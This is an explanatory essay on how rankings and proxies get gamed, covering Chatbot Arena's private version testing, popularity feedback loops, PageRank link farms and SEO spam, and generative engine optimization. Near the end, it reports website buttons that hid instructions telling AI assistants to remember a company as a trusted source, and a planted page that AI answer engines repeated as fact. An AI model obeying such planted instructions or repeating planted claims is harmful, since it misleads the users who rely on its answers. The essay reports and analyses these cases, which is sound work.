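The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a company that tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the best score gains about 2.0 standard errors by luck alone. Singh and colleagues put the standard error at 6.34 points after 3,000 votes, which makes the gain about 13 points. Thirteen points corresponds to a small difference in quality, but it is enough to pass several rivals in a crowded part of the table.

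For 50 equally good versions, the same arithmetic gives 14 points. Arena's simulation gave 11, and a rougher formula in the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18, so the two sides hardly disagree about luck. They disagree mainly about versions that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that criticizes the simulation, says the simulation counts the choice of a truly better model as luck, and that finding the better model is part of a benchmark's job.

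Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring version will then score about 42 points above the average, of which about 38 are real and 4 are luck. The note is therefore right that most of a large gain would reflect a better model, at least as judged by Arena's votes.

But those votes are also a proxy, and selecting among 27 versions favours whatever appeals to the voters. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Arena then added the ordinary public version as a separate entry.

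Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena's data helps a model more on Arena-style questions than on others. They trained three copies of a model that differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena, and compared each with one of Meta's smaller models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of the size of any gain in the live ranking. But the contrast between the two tests suggests that training on Arena data taught the model to handle Arena's questions without making it better in general.

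Access to these data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of them, while 83 open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the battles in the sample, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They showed in a simulation that retiring one model while users' questions are changing can alter the ranking of the remaining models.

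### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy and cited its March 2024 announcement. In that post, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, said it worked with open-source and commercial developers on "preview testing" of their latest models. Arena also said that any developer could test several versions if there was capacity. It promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests that the earlier wording had left it unclear.

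Luck does fade as new users vote, which was Arena's other main defence, but it fades slowly if the old votes stay in the count. A lucky 13-point gain from 3,000 votes falls to about 8 points after another 2,000 votes, and to 1 point only after about 35,000 new votes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release.

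In September, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, published rules that went further in one way. They marked the score of any model with earlier anonymous tests as preliminary until it had "enough" new votes, but did not specify a number. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added a way to publish a score up to two weeks before a model's general release, if the developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. No one can now stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

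Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version, keeps these rules. They make it harder to release a different model from the one that earned the score. But Arena still gives developers the results of anonymous tests privately and sets no fixed limit on how many versions they can test, so a developer can try many and release the best. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

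### How many hidden versions could a lead survive?

An outsider sees only the published score and can't know how many other versions the developer tested and discarded. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many versions a developer could have hidden before its model's lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that the developer had a better model.

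How overrated the top scorer is depends on how closely the versions' scores are correlated. If two versions of a model get the same test questions right and wrong, they share the same luck, and choosing between them gains little. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions call for as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

That correlation is hard to estimate even with full data. In one family of five related models, it was about 0.90 across all individual questions but only 0.46 for the overall score. The overall score gave equal weight to a maths test with 1,319 questions and a knowledge test with 14,042, and the smaller test produced 91% of the random variation. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the knowledge test, instead of single questions, as the random sample, the correlation of the overall scores rose to 0.92. On Arena, each version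 has its own battles, and they found almost no correlation between the scores of models from the same company, so each hidden version adds nearly as much luck as a fully independent one would.

Their main audit covered the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on fixed tests. It examined 394 cases in which a model ranked immediately above one from another developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as good evidence even if the developer had tested only one version. The leading model's advantage could still count as good evidence if its developer had tested 13 to 17 hidden versions, under their two main assumptions about the correlation, but not if it had tested 27, as Meta had on Arena. On a later edition of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead held up even with 27 versions under every adjustment in their main analysis.

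## When a high rank raises the proxy by itself

In most rankings, a high rank can raise the proxy without any cheating. Searchers click on the top result partly because it is at the top, and some later link to the page. The next ranking counts those links, which helps keep the page at the top. The same loop can run on clicks, sales, downloads or citations. Arena avoids it because its voters don't know which models they are comparing.

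The proxy is then partly an effect of the ranking. If a page gained links because it was ranked at the top, a ranker who treats those links as new evidence of quality counts the old ranking twice.

### Two equally good pages

Suppose pages A and B are equally good, but A happens to have 12 links and B has 10. A search engine ranks them by number of links, so A appears above B. Each month, A gets 700 clicks and B gets 300 because of their positions. One visitor in a hundred links to the page they visited, so A gains seven links a month and B gains three. After a year, A has 96 links and B has 46.

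If the two pages had been equally visible, the chance of 84 or more of the 120 new links going to A would have been less than one in 100,000. A ranker who ignored visibility would conclude that A was almost certainly better. But A had 8,400 visits and B had 3,600, and 1% of each page's visitors linked to it, so the new links are no evidence of a difference in quality. A gained more links only because it started with 12 and B with 10. If those starting counts had been swapped, B would have finished the year with 96.

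Even a better page may never catch up. If 2% of B's visitors linked to it and 1% of A's visitors linked to A, B would gain six links a month to A's seven. To overtake A, B would need visitors who link more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as often as A's. In this example, the loop can keep a moderately better page behind, but not a much better one.

Jones, in *Creating Networks Through Search*, similarly objects to treating PageRank as a poll in which every link is a vote. A crowd judges well only if its members judge independently, but people tend to link to pages that already have many links. Jones concludes that PageRank finds the web's hubs, which may or may not be its best pages.

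### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

This effect is hard to measure in a real market, which runs only once, so nobody can tell how a hit would have done with a different start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

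The researchers ran two consecutive experiments, each with about 7,000 people. A fifth of the participants chose songs without any information about other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could see only how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

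The experiments measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to this audience, by its share of downloads among the people who chose independently. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The same song's share also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group, so sampling noise can't account for all the variation. Both the inequality and the variation between worlds were greater in the second experiment, where the site ranked the songs.

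Better songs did better on average. Salganik and colleagues found that the best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, so even when quality made a song a hit, it didn't determine how big the hit was. You could have used a chart from one of these worlds to pick out the very good and very bad songs fairly well, but not to rank the rest reliably.

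The two experiments aren't entirely comparable, because the layout changed along with the order of the songs, and the second group of participants was 74% female, compared with 36% in the first. The second experiment also doesn't show whether people picked the top song because others had liked it or because it came first. Position may well have mattered, since the median participant listened to only one song. The reason for the choice makes little difference to a ranker, because either kind raises the song's next count.

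Another experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested whether false popularity could sustain itself. The researchers inverted the true popularity of the songs and let 12,207 people use the market. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

### Do search engines bury new pages?

The loop should hurt new pages most, because they start with almost no links however good they are. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues point out that popularity correlates very weakly with quality among new pages that few people have visited or linked to.

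Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, tried to calculate how long such a page would have to wait. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared how many links pointed to each of the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. Search engines weren't necessarily responsible, since people who browse from link to link also come across well-linked pages more often. So Cho and Roy compared two models of how people find pages.

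In their surfing model, people only follow links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, meaning the share of users who like it. In their search model, people find pages only through a search engine, which gives everyone the same list in order of popularity. Search logs suggested that clicks are proportional to rank^(−3/2), where the top result has rank 1. Data from a large crawl of the web suggested that rank is in turn proportional to popularity^(−3/2). Putting the two together gives

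visits ∝ (popularity^(−3/2))^(−3/2) = popularity^(9/4)

A page that is nine times as popular as another then gets 140 times as many visits. Cho and Roy applied both models to a page that everyone would like if they saw it, but that only one user in 100 million likes at the start. The page becomes popular in less than 25 units of time when users find pages by surfing, but takes 1,650 when they find them by search, about 66 times as long. For nearly all of those 1,650 units, hardly anyone notices the page. Once people do, its popularity rises sharply almost immediately.

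The factor of 66 depends heavily on how many users like the page at the start. By the same formula, a page would need about 93 units of time by search if one user in ten million liked it at first, but only about 5 if one in a million did, which is quicker than by surfing. So the model predicts a very long wait for pages that hardly anyone knows, and a fast rise for good pages that already have a small following.

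Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, checked the theory against traffic data for 28,164 websites. With Cho and Roy's exponent of 9/4, a site with ten times as many links as another should get about 178 times the traffic. Fortunato and colleagues estimated the exponent at 1.8, which gives 63 times. The surfing model, which assumes a web without search engines, gives ten times. In the data, the figure was about six times over much of the range, corresponding to an exponent of 0.8, so traffic was less concentrated than even the surfing model predicts.

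Fortunato and colleagues explained the gap by dropping the assumption that everyone sees the same list. A real query returns only the pages that match it, sometimes very few. They estimated how clicks fall with rank, and by that estimate the first page on a list of a million would get about four billion times as many clicks as the last. If a query matches only ten pages, the first gets about 40 times as many as the tenth, even if those two would be first and last on the full list. An obscure page about a rare beetle can rank first whenever someone searches for that beetle. When they simulated queries with a realistic mix of long and short result lists, the traffic matched their data over a ten-thousandfold range.

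The match is impressive for such a simple model, but the data were rough. The traffic figures came from users of a toolbar made by the company Alexa, who may not have been typical. The figures also covered whole sites, while the link counts covered only each site's main page. Fortunato and colleagues mentioned another possible explanation, that people feel less need to link to pages that search engines already make easy to find.

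If new links arrive in proportion to traffic, the leading page's relative lead grows when the exponent is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In the earlier example, two equally good pages have 12 and 10 links. With an exponent of 9/4, the leader gains 1.5 new links for every one the other gains, so its relative lead grows. With an exponent of 1, it gains 1.2, so the ratio stays the same. With an exponent of 0.8, it gains 1.16, so its relative lead slowly shrinks.

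The 0.8 is an average over sites on many subjects, though. Pages that compete for the same query still share one list, and Cho and Roy had suggested that their model could describe the pages returned for a single query, such as "XML". Both papers can therefore be right. Search engines may have spread traffic across many subjects while still making new pages on a crowded subject wait for visitors. The traffic data don't show how long those pages waited, because they cover the distribution of visits at one time and don't follow any page from its beginning.

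### Feeds and AI assistants

A recommendation feed can react to people's behaviour much faster than a ranking that waits for links. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where the average user gets about 400 videos a day. A campaign changed the ranking of at most one in 400 recommendations. During the campaign week, total usage rose by about 2% and night-time usage by nearly 15%, and some increase in engagement lasted for several weeks. The paper attributes this to the recommender itself adapting to the campaign. That makes the result good evidence that a small change in ranking can reinforce itself, but the experiment measured how much people watched, not whether the feed overrated any video.

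AI search seems to rely slightly less on popular sites than ordinary search does. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary Google results with Google's Gemini model and with AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the results, on 11,500 queries. Both AI systems were significantly less likely to draw on popular websites, but they used more content from sites that Google owns. The difference in popularity may be small. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of the domains in ordinary results were among the 1,000 most visited, compared with 34% for AI Overviews. Still, the overviews often draw on sites well down the list of ordinary results. On average, 53% of the domains behind an overview were missing from the top ten.

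For scientific citations, the evidence conflicts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for works that don't exist. Such references became much more common after AI writing tools spread, and they show whom the tools tend to credit. When an invented reference named real researchers, those researchers had on average 58.3% more citations and 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues call that last result only suggestive, and it could have arisen without AI, because the people who let invented references through had usually published less than their peers, and newcomers may cite famous names anyway.

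An earlier study by four of the same researchers found the opposite tendency. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' references before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI use, with non-users as a control group. After adopting AI, authors cited works that were about 0.38 years younger and had 2.34% lower citation impact. Users of an AI search tool also reached less-cited papers. But the data end in June 2024, about when the steepest rise in invented references began. The method also counts people as AI users even if they only used it to polish an abstract and chose every reference themselves.

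In a controlled test, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps. Depending on the model, the chosen works had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices, though the gap was much smaller, and for some models reversed, when the sentence disagreed with the cited work. The human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases, while the models chose such work in at most 1.6%. The models therefore favoured highly cited work but relied less on personal connections, another common reason for citing a paper that has little to do with its quality.

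Models can favour the same papers even when they can't see citation counts. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 real papers, with false author names and no citation counts, and let them cite up to ten. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% expected by chance, and models from different companies largely agreed on which papers to favour. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them did most of the work. Being cited didn't make a paper more likely to appear in later sets, so the experiment had no popularity loop. But if many researchers accepted such suggestions, a paper could collect hundreds of citations that all reflected much the same judgement.

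## How ranked parties fake the proxy: links, PageRank and search spam

A page near the top of the results collects links without any effort from its owner, because people find it first. But owners can also make links themselves. Anyone can publish any number of pages with any number of links on them, so a ranker that counts links lets owners endorse their own pages.

### What PageRank computes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed PageRank as graduate students at Stanford. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, gave this formula in 1998:

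PR(A) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and *d* is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and each of those pages receives 85% of its share. A page with a score of 10 and five links adds 1.7 to each page it links to, while a page with a score of 1 and fifty links adds 0.017. Every page also gets 0.15, even if no pages link to it. Because each score depends on other pages' scores, the computer starts with rough values and repeats the calculation until they settle. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on one workstation.

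They justified the formula by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank reflects how often the surfer visits it. The paper mistakenly gives the chance of getting bored as *d*, when the formula needs it to be 1 − *d*. It also says the scores add up to one, but under the formula as written they average one, provided that every page has at least one outgoing link. A score of 20 therefore means 20 times the average.

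In 1998 a link still earned its author nothing and sent readers away, so it was good evidence of the linked page's quality. Brin and Page reasoned that Yahoo's home page was unlikely to link to a broken or poor page, so even one link from it was strong evidence.

Google's founders knew that search engines were being manipulated. Commercial (.com) sites had grown from 1.5% of web servers in 1993 to over 60% in 1997, and some companies already specialized in manipulating search engines for profit. Site owners had abused the hidden descriptive text on their pages so much that it was largely useless for ranking. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name.

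Links looked safer because they came from other people. Brin and Page wrote that if the bored surfer always jumped to one chosen page or group of pages, it could be "nearly impossible" to deliberately mislead the system. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which they wrote with Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, made a similar claim for these personalized versions, because a page would need links from either one important page or many unimportant ones to rank high. At worst, someone could buy links, but that would cost money.

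Both assurances were about the personalized version of PageRank, while in the standard version the surfer could jump to any page. The second also had a gap, because getting links from many unimportant pages is hard if they belong to many people, but one person can write them all.

### The link farm

Suppose a spammer creates *k* throwaway pages. Each has a single link, to a target page, and the target links back to all *k* of them. Nobody else links to any of these pages. Let *T* be the target's score and *B* the score of each throwaway page. The target divides its score *k* ways, so

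*B* = (1 − *d*) + *dT*/*k*

The target receives the full share of all *k* pages:

*T* = (1 − *d*) + *dkB*

Putting the first equation into the second gives *T* = (1 − *d*) + *dk*(1 − *d*) + *d*²*T*, or (1 − *d*²)*T* = (1 − *d*)(1 + *dk*). Since 1 − *d*² is (1 − *d*)(1 + *d*), dividing by it leaves

*T* = (1 + *dk*)/(1 + *d*)

With *d* = 0.85 and 1,000 throwaway pages, the target scores 460 times the average (851/1.85). Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina derived this result in *Link Spam Alliances* (2005) and proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

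The farm's 1,001 pages have a total score of 1,001, the same as 1,001 average pages, but the farm concentrates 46% of it on the target page. The target's links back to the throwaway pages keep the score circulating inside the farm. If the target linked to outside pages instead, it would score only about 128.

Matching this would take many ordinary links. In *How to make the top ten*, Fortunato and Boguñá found that a page's PageRank is on average about 0.15 plus 0.85 times the ratio of its incoming links to the average number. A score of 460 normally goes with about 540 times as many links as the average page has. They pointed out that a site owner could use the formula to estimate how many links a new page would need to reach a given position, though actual positions were scattered around the prediction.

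Farms do even better when they cooperate. Suppose two spammers, each with 1,000 throwaway pages, remove the links from their targets back to those pages and link the two targets to each other. Each target then scores 851 instead of 460, because the targets no longer pass any score to the throwaway pages.

All this assumes that pages cost nothing. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assumed instead that the size of a farm is limited, because domain names, hosting and hardware cost money and the work takes time. The search engine also has to find and index the throwaway pages. But a program can generate pages on a single site almost for free, and the target's score grows in proportion to their number.

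### Could a better formula stop it?

If pages are free to create, no ranking formula that uses only links can resist spam. Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) proved this in a few lines in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*. Suppose a spammer copies the entire web, including its links, and publishes the copy beside the original. The web then has two identical halves with no links between them. At least one half must get 50% or more of the total score, and the links don't show which half is the original. So there is always a case in which the spammer's half gets that share without the spammer buying any existing pages.

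The proof covers every ranking that doesn't start from some pages known to be honest. Starting from such pages is one of the remedies discussed later. The proof describes a worst case, since nobody is going to copy the whole web and real search engines also look at things other than links.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2004) reported in *Web Spam Taxonomy* that spam had recently increased dramatically and was degrading search results. In *Ranking the Web Frontier*, Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin (2004) calculated standard PageRank for 100 million pages that IBM had downloaded. Of the top 20 pages, 11 were pornographic, and all 11 seemed to have got there through link farms, in which many pages pass their minimum score to one. When the researchers let the random surfer jump only to two trusted sites, there was no pornography in the top 1,000.

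They also tried ranking whole hosts (the part of a web address that names the site) instead of single pages, so that adding pages to a site wouldn't help. This worked better, and they found only 14 of the top 100 hosts questionable. But one pornography company already had 1,442,013 host names, and they could see no purpose for these except to manipulate this kind of ranking.

A ranker can't simply penalize everything shaped like a link farm, because large honest sites have a similar shape. Nearly all their inner pages link to the home page, which links back to many of them. Eiron and colleagues noticed this when they looked at 55 newspapers. The *New York Times* blocked their program from reading most of its site, so its home page got no credit from its own articles, and 24 of the other papers ranked above it.

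### Other people's links

A spammer can also place links on other people's pages. Suppose a popular blog post has a score of 100 and 20 links, one of which leads to a link farm's target page. By the formula in *Link Spam Alliances*, that link raises the target's score by about 15, as much as adding 33 throwaway pages to the farm would.

The easiest way to get such a link was to post it as a comment. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel described the method in the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval*, edited by Davison (2005). A simple program visited random blogs and wikis and left comments containing links. Unlike email spam, which has to persuade somebody, these comments didn't need a human reader, because the links were meant for search engines to count.

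In early 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN Search agreed to ignore links that carried a "nofollow" tag, which blog software could add to every link in a comment. The search engines then also ignored the honest links that commenters left, and many bloggers disliked the tag. When Mishne and colleagues wrote, even the Yahoo blog that had announced the tag wasn't using it.

Site owners can also trade links. In the same volume, Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López calculated that a group of existing pages can multiply its combined PageRank by at most 1/0.15, or about 7, by linking to one another. This limit is far below 460 because it applies to the group's total, while a farm adds new pages and concentrates their score on one. The gain is smaller for groups that already have many outside links pointing to them.

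Trading links can still move a site a long way up the rankings. Baeza-Yates and colleagues studied the links between 310,486 Spanish websites and picked 242 sites that an agency had certified for quality. On average, these ranked above 77% of all the sites. In a simulation that changed only the links, connecting each of the 242 to all the others raised that figure to 99%. Linking each to only about ten of the others raised it to 98.5%.

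Sites can also buy links. Page and Brin had thought the cost would keep this under control, but for a large shop, links cost little compared with the sales that a first place could bring. In February 2011, the *New York Times* reported that thousands of links on unrelated websites led to pages of the American department store J. C. Penney, which had spent the Christmas season at or near the top of Google's results for words such as "dresses" and "bedding". The company denied arranging the links. Google demoted it by hand, and within days its average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 to 52.

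Plain PageRank can't distinguish a link that recommends a site from one that warns against it, so links from complaints can also raise a site's ranking. *A Bully By Any Other Name* (2011) opens with a *New York Times* story about Clarabelle Rodriguez, who searched for a brand of glasses, ordered from a site near the top of Google's results called DecorMyEyes, and had a miserable experience. The owner told the newspaper that he treated customers badly on purpose because their online complaints pushed his site up. Google changed its ranking within days of the story, but said that most of the links on complaint sites carried the nofollow tag and so didn't count, which means the owner's explanation was probably at least partly wrong.

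### Pages written for the query

As links became harder to fake, writing pages to match what people typed became more attractive. Demand Media, which Marinos singled out in 2010, bought records of searches from internet providers, picked out subjects that would attract advertising, and commissioned an article on each. Marinos thought that Google's software couldn't recognize such pages, and that Google could only remove the whole site from its results, which it hadn't been willing to do.

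Google found another way less than a year later, with a February 2011 update called Panda that noticeably changed about 12% of searches in the United States. Google had asked people questions about sites, such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card, and then looked for measurable features that would reproduce the answers. Panda lowered the rankings of whole sites, so a content farm couldn't escape by improving a few articles. The first version barely affected eHow, Demand Media's main site, but eHow lost much of its traffic after a second version in April.

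Penguin followed in April 2012 and affected about 3% of searches in English. It demoted sites that had built up unnatural links, and owners who had bought links began paying to have them removed. It also created a new way to cheat, by pointing bad links at a competitor's site. Google responded with a tool that let owners disown links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly ignore bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to.

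Marinos was too pessimistic about Google's chances against one kind of spam, but right that spammers would look for the next gap. By March 2024, Google had to write rules against mass-produced pages, whether people or machines wrote them, and against buying an expired domain name to inherit the links it had earned. Another rule covered respected sites that rented out part of their site to a marketing firm. In the last two cases, the links are genuine, but they now benefit pages that someone else wrote.

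### Has search got worse?

It is hard to tell whether all this has harmed search results, because someone has to measure quality without using the proxies that may have been gamed. In one small early test, which Fortunato and Boguñá cite, people judged the top ten results for five queries. They found 60% of the results relevant whether the pages were ranked by PageRank or by the plain number of links.

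By 2006, links were no longer the best available evidence of a page's quality. In *Beyond PageRank*, Richardson, Prakash and Brill trained a program to rank pages using features unrelated to links, and it did considerably better than PageRank. Adding data on how often people visited each page improved it further. The researchers worked at Microsoft, a competitor of Google. Their result doesn't show how much of PageRank's weakness was due to spam.

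In the best-known recent study, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues repeatedly ran 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo over a year. Many review sites use affiliate marketing, earning a commission when a reader follows a link to a shop and buys something. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web did this, but most of the high-ranking ones did. Higher-ranked pages were on average more optimized for search engines and showed signs of poorer writing.

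We would expect this if the people who gain most from a high position work hardest to get one. But Bevendorff and colleagues counted affiliate links and measured features of the text, which are proxies too. They didn't ask searchers whether the reviews had helped them, and a careful reviewer may also earn a living from affiliate commissions.

The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether results were better in 2010. Google's results improved somewhat during that year, though the researchers found that the effect of each crackdown on spam tended to wear off. Google replied, fairly, that product reviews are a narrow sample of what people search for. But a high position in these searches is among the most valuable, so they are a reasonable place to look for gaming.

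### Copying the winner

On the real web, nobody outside the search engine can see exactly what changed and why, so Nimrod Raifer, Fiana Raiber, Moshe Tennenholtz and Oren Kurland set up small ranking competitions, described in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). Students who didn't know the ranking formula wrote short documents that competed for first place on a given query. After each round, they saw the ranking and one another's documents, and could rewrite their own before the next.

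The students gradually made their documents more like those that had ranked first in earlier rounds. Raifer and colleagues also analysed the competition mathematically, as a repeated game between authors who don't know how the ranker works, and the analysis supported the same strategy. The winning document is the best available evidence of what the formula rewards, so an author can game a secret formula without working it out. Copying may spread the winner's real merits, but it also spreads features that helped the winner only by luck. If everyone copies one document, searchers get several versions of the same answer.

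A search engine can exploit this habit to steer what authors write. In *Driving the Herd* (2021), Gregory Goren and colleagues from the same group showed in further competitions that it could move authors towards longer documents, for instance, by choosing what to reward or by giving them a suitable example to follow.

In newer competitions, language models write some or all of the documents. Niv Bardas and colleagues (2025) entered a language model in competitions like these, and its rewrites raised the documents' positions while staying readable and close to the original meaning. Tommy Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) built a simulator in which language models write all the documents, which allows far larger competitions than are possible with a class of students. The simulated authors' behavior depends on the model and its instructions, so the simulator is convenient for exploring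 strategies but gives weaker evidence about people than the student competitions do.

### Writing for answer engines

An AI answer engine searches the web, reads some of the results and writes a reply that cites a few of them. A site can gain from being quoted even if nobody sees it in a list of results. It doesn't need a high rank to be quoted, since Google's AI Overviews often draw on sites outside the top ten.

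Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice of optimizing web pages for AI-generated answers in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2023). They assembled 10,000 queries, gave a language model five web sources for each, and rewrote one source to see whether the answer would use more of it. Adding quotations, statistics or references to other sources increased the source's share of the answer by up to 40%, but repeating keywords, an older search spam technique, did not help.

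Those features usually accompany careful work, which is presumably why the model responds to them, but they are also easy to add to careless work. The experiment changed only one source at a time. The gain should shrink once every site makes the same changes, because space in an answer is limited and a site can only increase its share by reducing that of others.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort it can take to manipulate AI answers. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first and an invented championship as evidence. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking to people who asked, although Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as true. The test was unusually easy because no other page on the web dealt with the question. But many real questions about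 small firms or new products are answered by only one or two pages, which the firm itself may have written.

The same month, Microsoft's security researchers described a less visible method. Some companies had put buttons on their websites that offered to summarize the page with an AI assistant, but also passed the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies. These were attempts, and it's unclear how often they changed a later answer. This method tries to alter the ranker itself instead of faking the proxy. Web pages couldn't do that to PageRank, because the only input it took from them was their links.

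### Is everything cheap to measure also cheap to fake?

Marinos assumes that a proxy that is easy to compute is also easy to fake. This is false for digital signatures, as it was for passwords. A signer combines a message with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone can check against the matching public key in a fraction of a millisecond. If the method is sound, producing a valid signature without the secret key would take impractically long.

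A property can be easy for the ranker to check but hard for the ranked party to produce, or the reverse. The difficulty of producing it can vary even within a single proxy, such as links. In 1998, a computer could count a link from a throwaway page as easily as one from Yahoo's home page, but the Yahoo link was much harder to get.

Signatures don't provide a better proxy for quality, though. A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed the page, and a spammer can sign rubbish. A search engine could favour pages signed by respected experts, but the signature would only prove that an expert approved the page, and someone could pay for that approval, just as shops paid for links. Cryptography can prevent forgery, but search spammers mostly create or buy real links to raise their rankings.

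A narrower version of the claim holds up better. Most of the proxies that search engines have used, such as words, links and a tidy layout, can be added to a page without improving it. They are easy to fake because the page's author controls them, and they would be just as easy to fake if they were hard to measure. PageRank took much more computation than counting keywords, but it was harder to fake only until people built link farms.

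### Who can outspend whom?

Marinos was right that manipulators can outspend the search engine on an average page among billions. But hardly anybody sees the average page, and a manipulated page does harm and earns money only if it ranks near the top. The top ten results for a million common queries come to at most ten million pages. If a language model could read each page for a tenth of a cent, reading them all would cost $10,000.

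The search engine can also give individual pages special attention. Farach-Colton and colleagues note that it could assign a person to watch a valuable page and remove it from the index if a spammer seemed to have acquired it. Google gave J. C. Penney this kind of individual attention. No shop can outspend Google on a single item once Google decides to look, so manipulators have to rely on going unnoticed.

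The ranker's work also applies to many pages at once. The 11 pornographic pages that Eiron and colleagues found had presumably taken their owners a lot of work, and one change to the random jump removed them all. Spammers can share their methods too, but they compete for the same ten places, so part of what each one spends only cancels out what the others spend.

Demand Media, Marinos's own worst case, succeeded by spending very little on each of a great many pages. Its writers were supposed to spend only twelve minutes on an article, rather than the hours one might expect of a manipulator. Most of the pages would never have been worth checking by hand.

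## How much a proxy still tells when stakes rise or faking gets cheap

Demand Media's articles cost very little to write, but a proxy can be reliable even when raising it takes little time or money. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a proxy can remain a perfect guide to quality even if people spend time and money on it only to look good. This requires that good candidates find it easier to raise than bad ones do.

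### When inflation does no harm

Spence's best-known example is education. Suppose employers can't observe ability, so they treat finishing a three-year course as evidence of it and pay graduates $20,000 extra. The course teaches nothing useful for the job, but each year costs an able worker the equivalent of $5,000 in fees and effort, and a less able worker $10,000. An able worker enrols because the total cost of $15,000 is less than the extra pay, while a less able worker, who would face a cost of $30,000, does not. The degree therefore identifies the able workers without error.

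Any course between two and four years long would work equally well. If the extra pay doubles to $40,000, though, the three-year course becomes worthwhile for everyone, and a degree no longer distinguishes able workers from the rest. Employers can restore the distinction by requiring a course of between four and eight years, but able workers then spend at least $20,000 to prove themselves instead of at least $10,000. If the extra pay stays at $20,000 and the cost of study halves for both groups, the required length is again between four and eight years. No requirement works if a year of study costs both groups the same, because any course that attracts able workers then attracts everyone.

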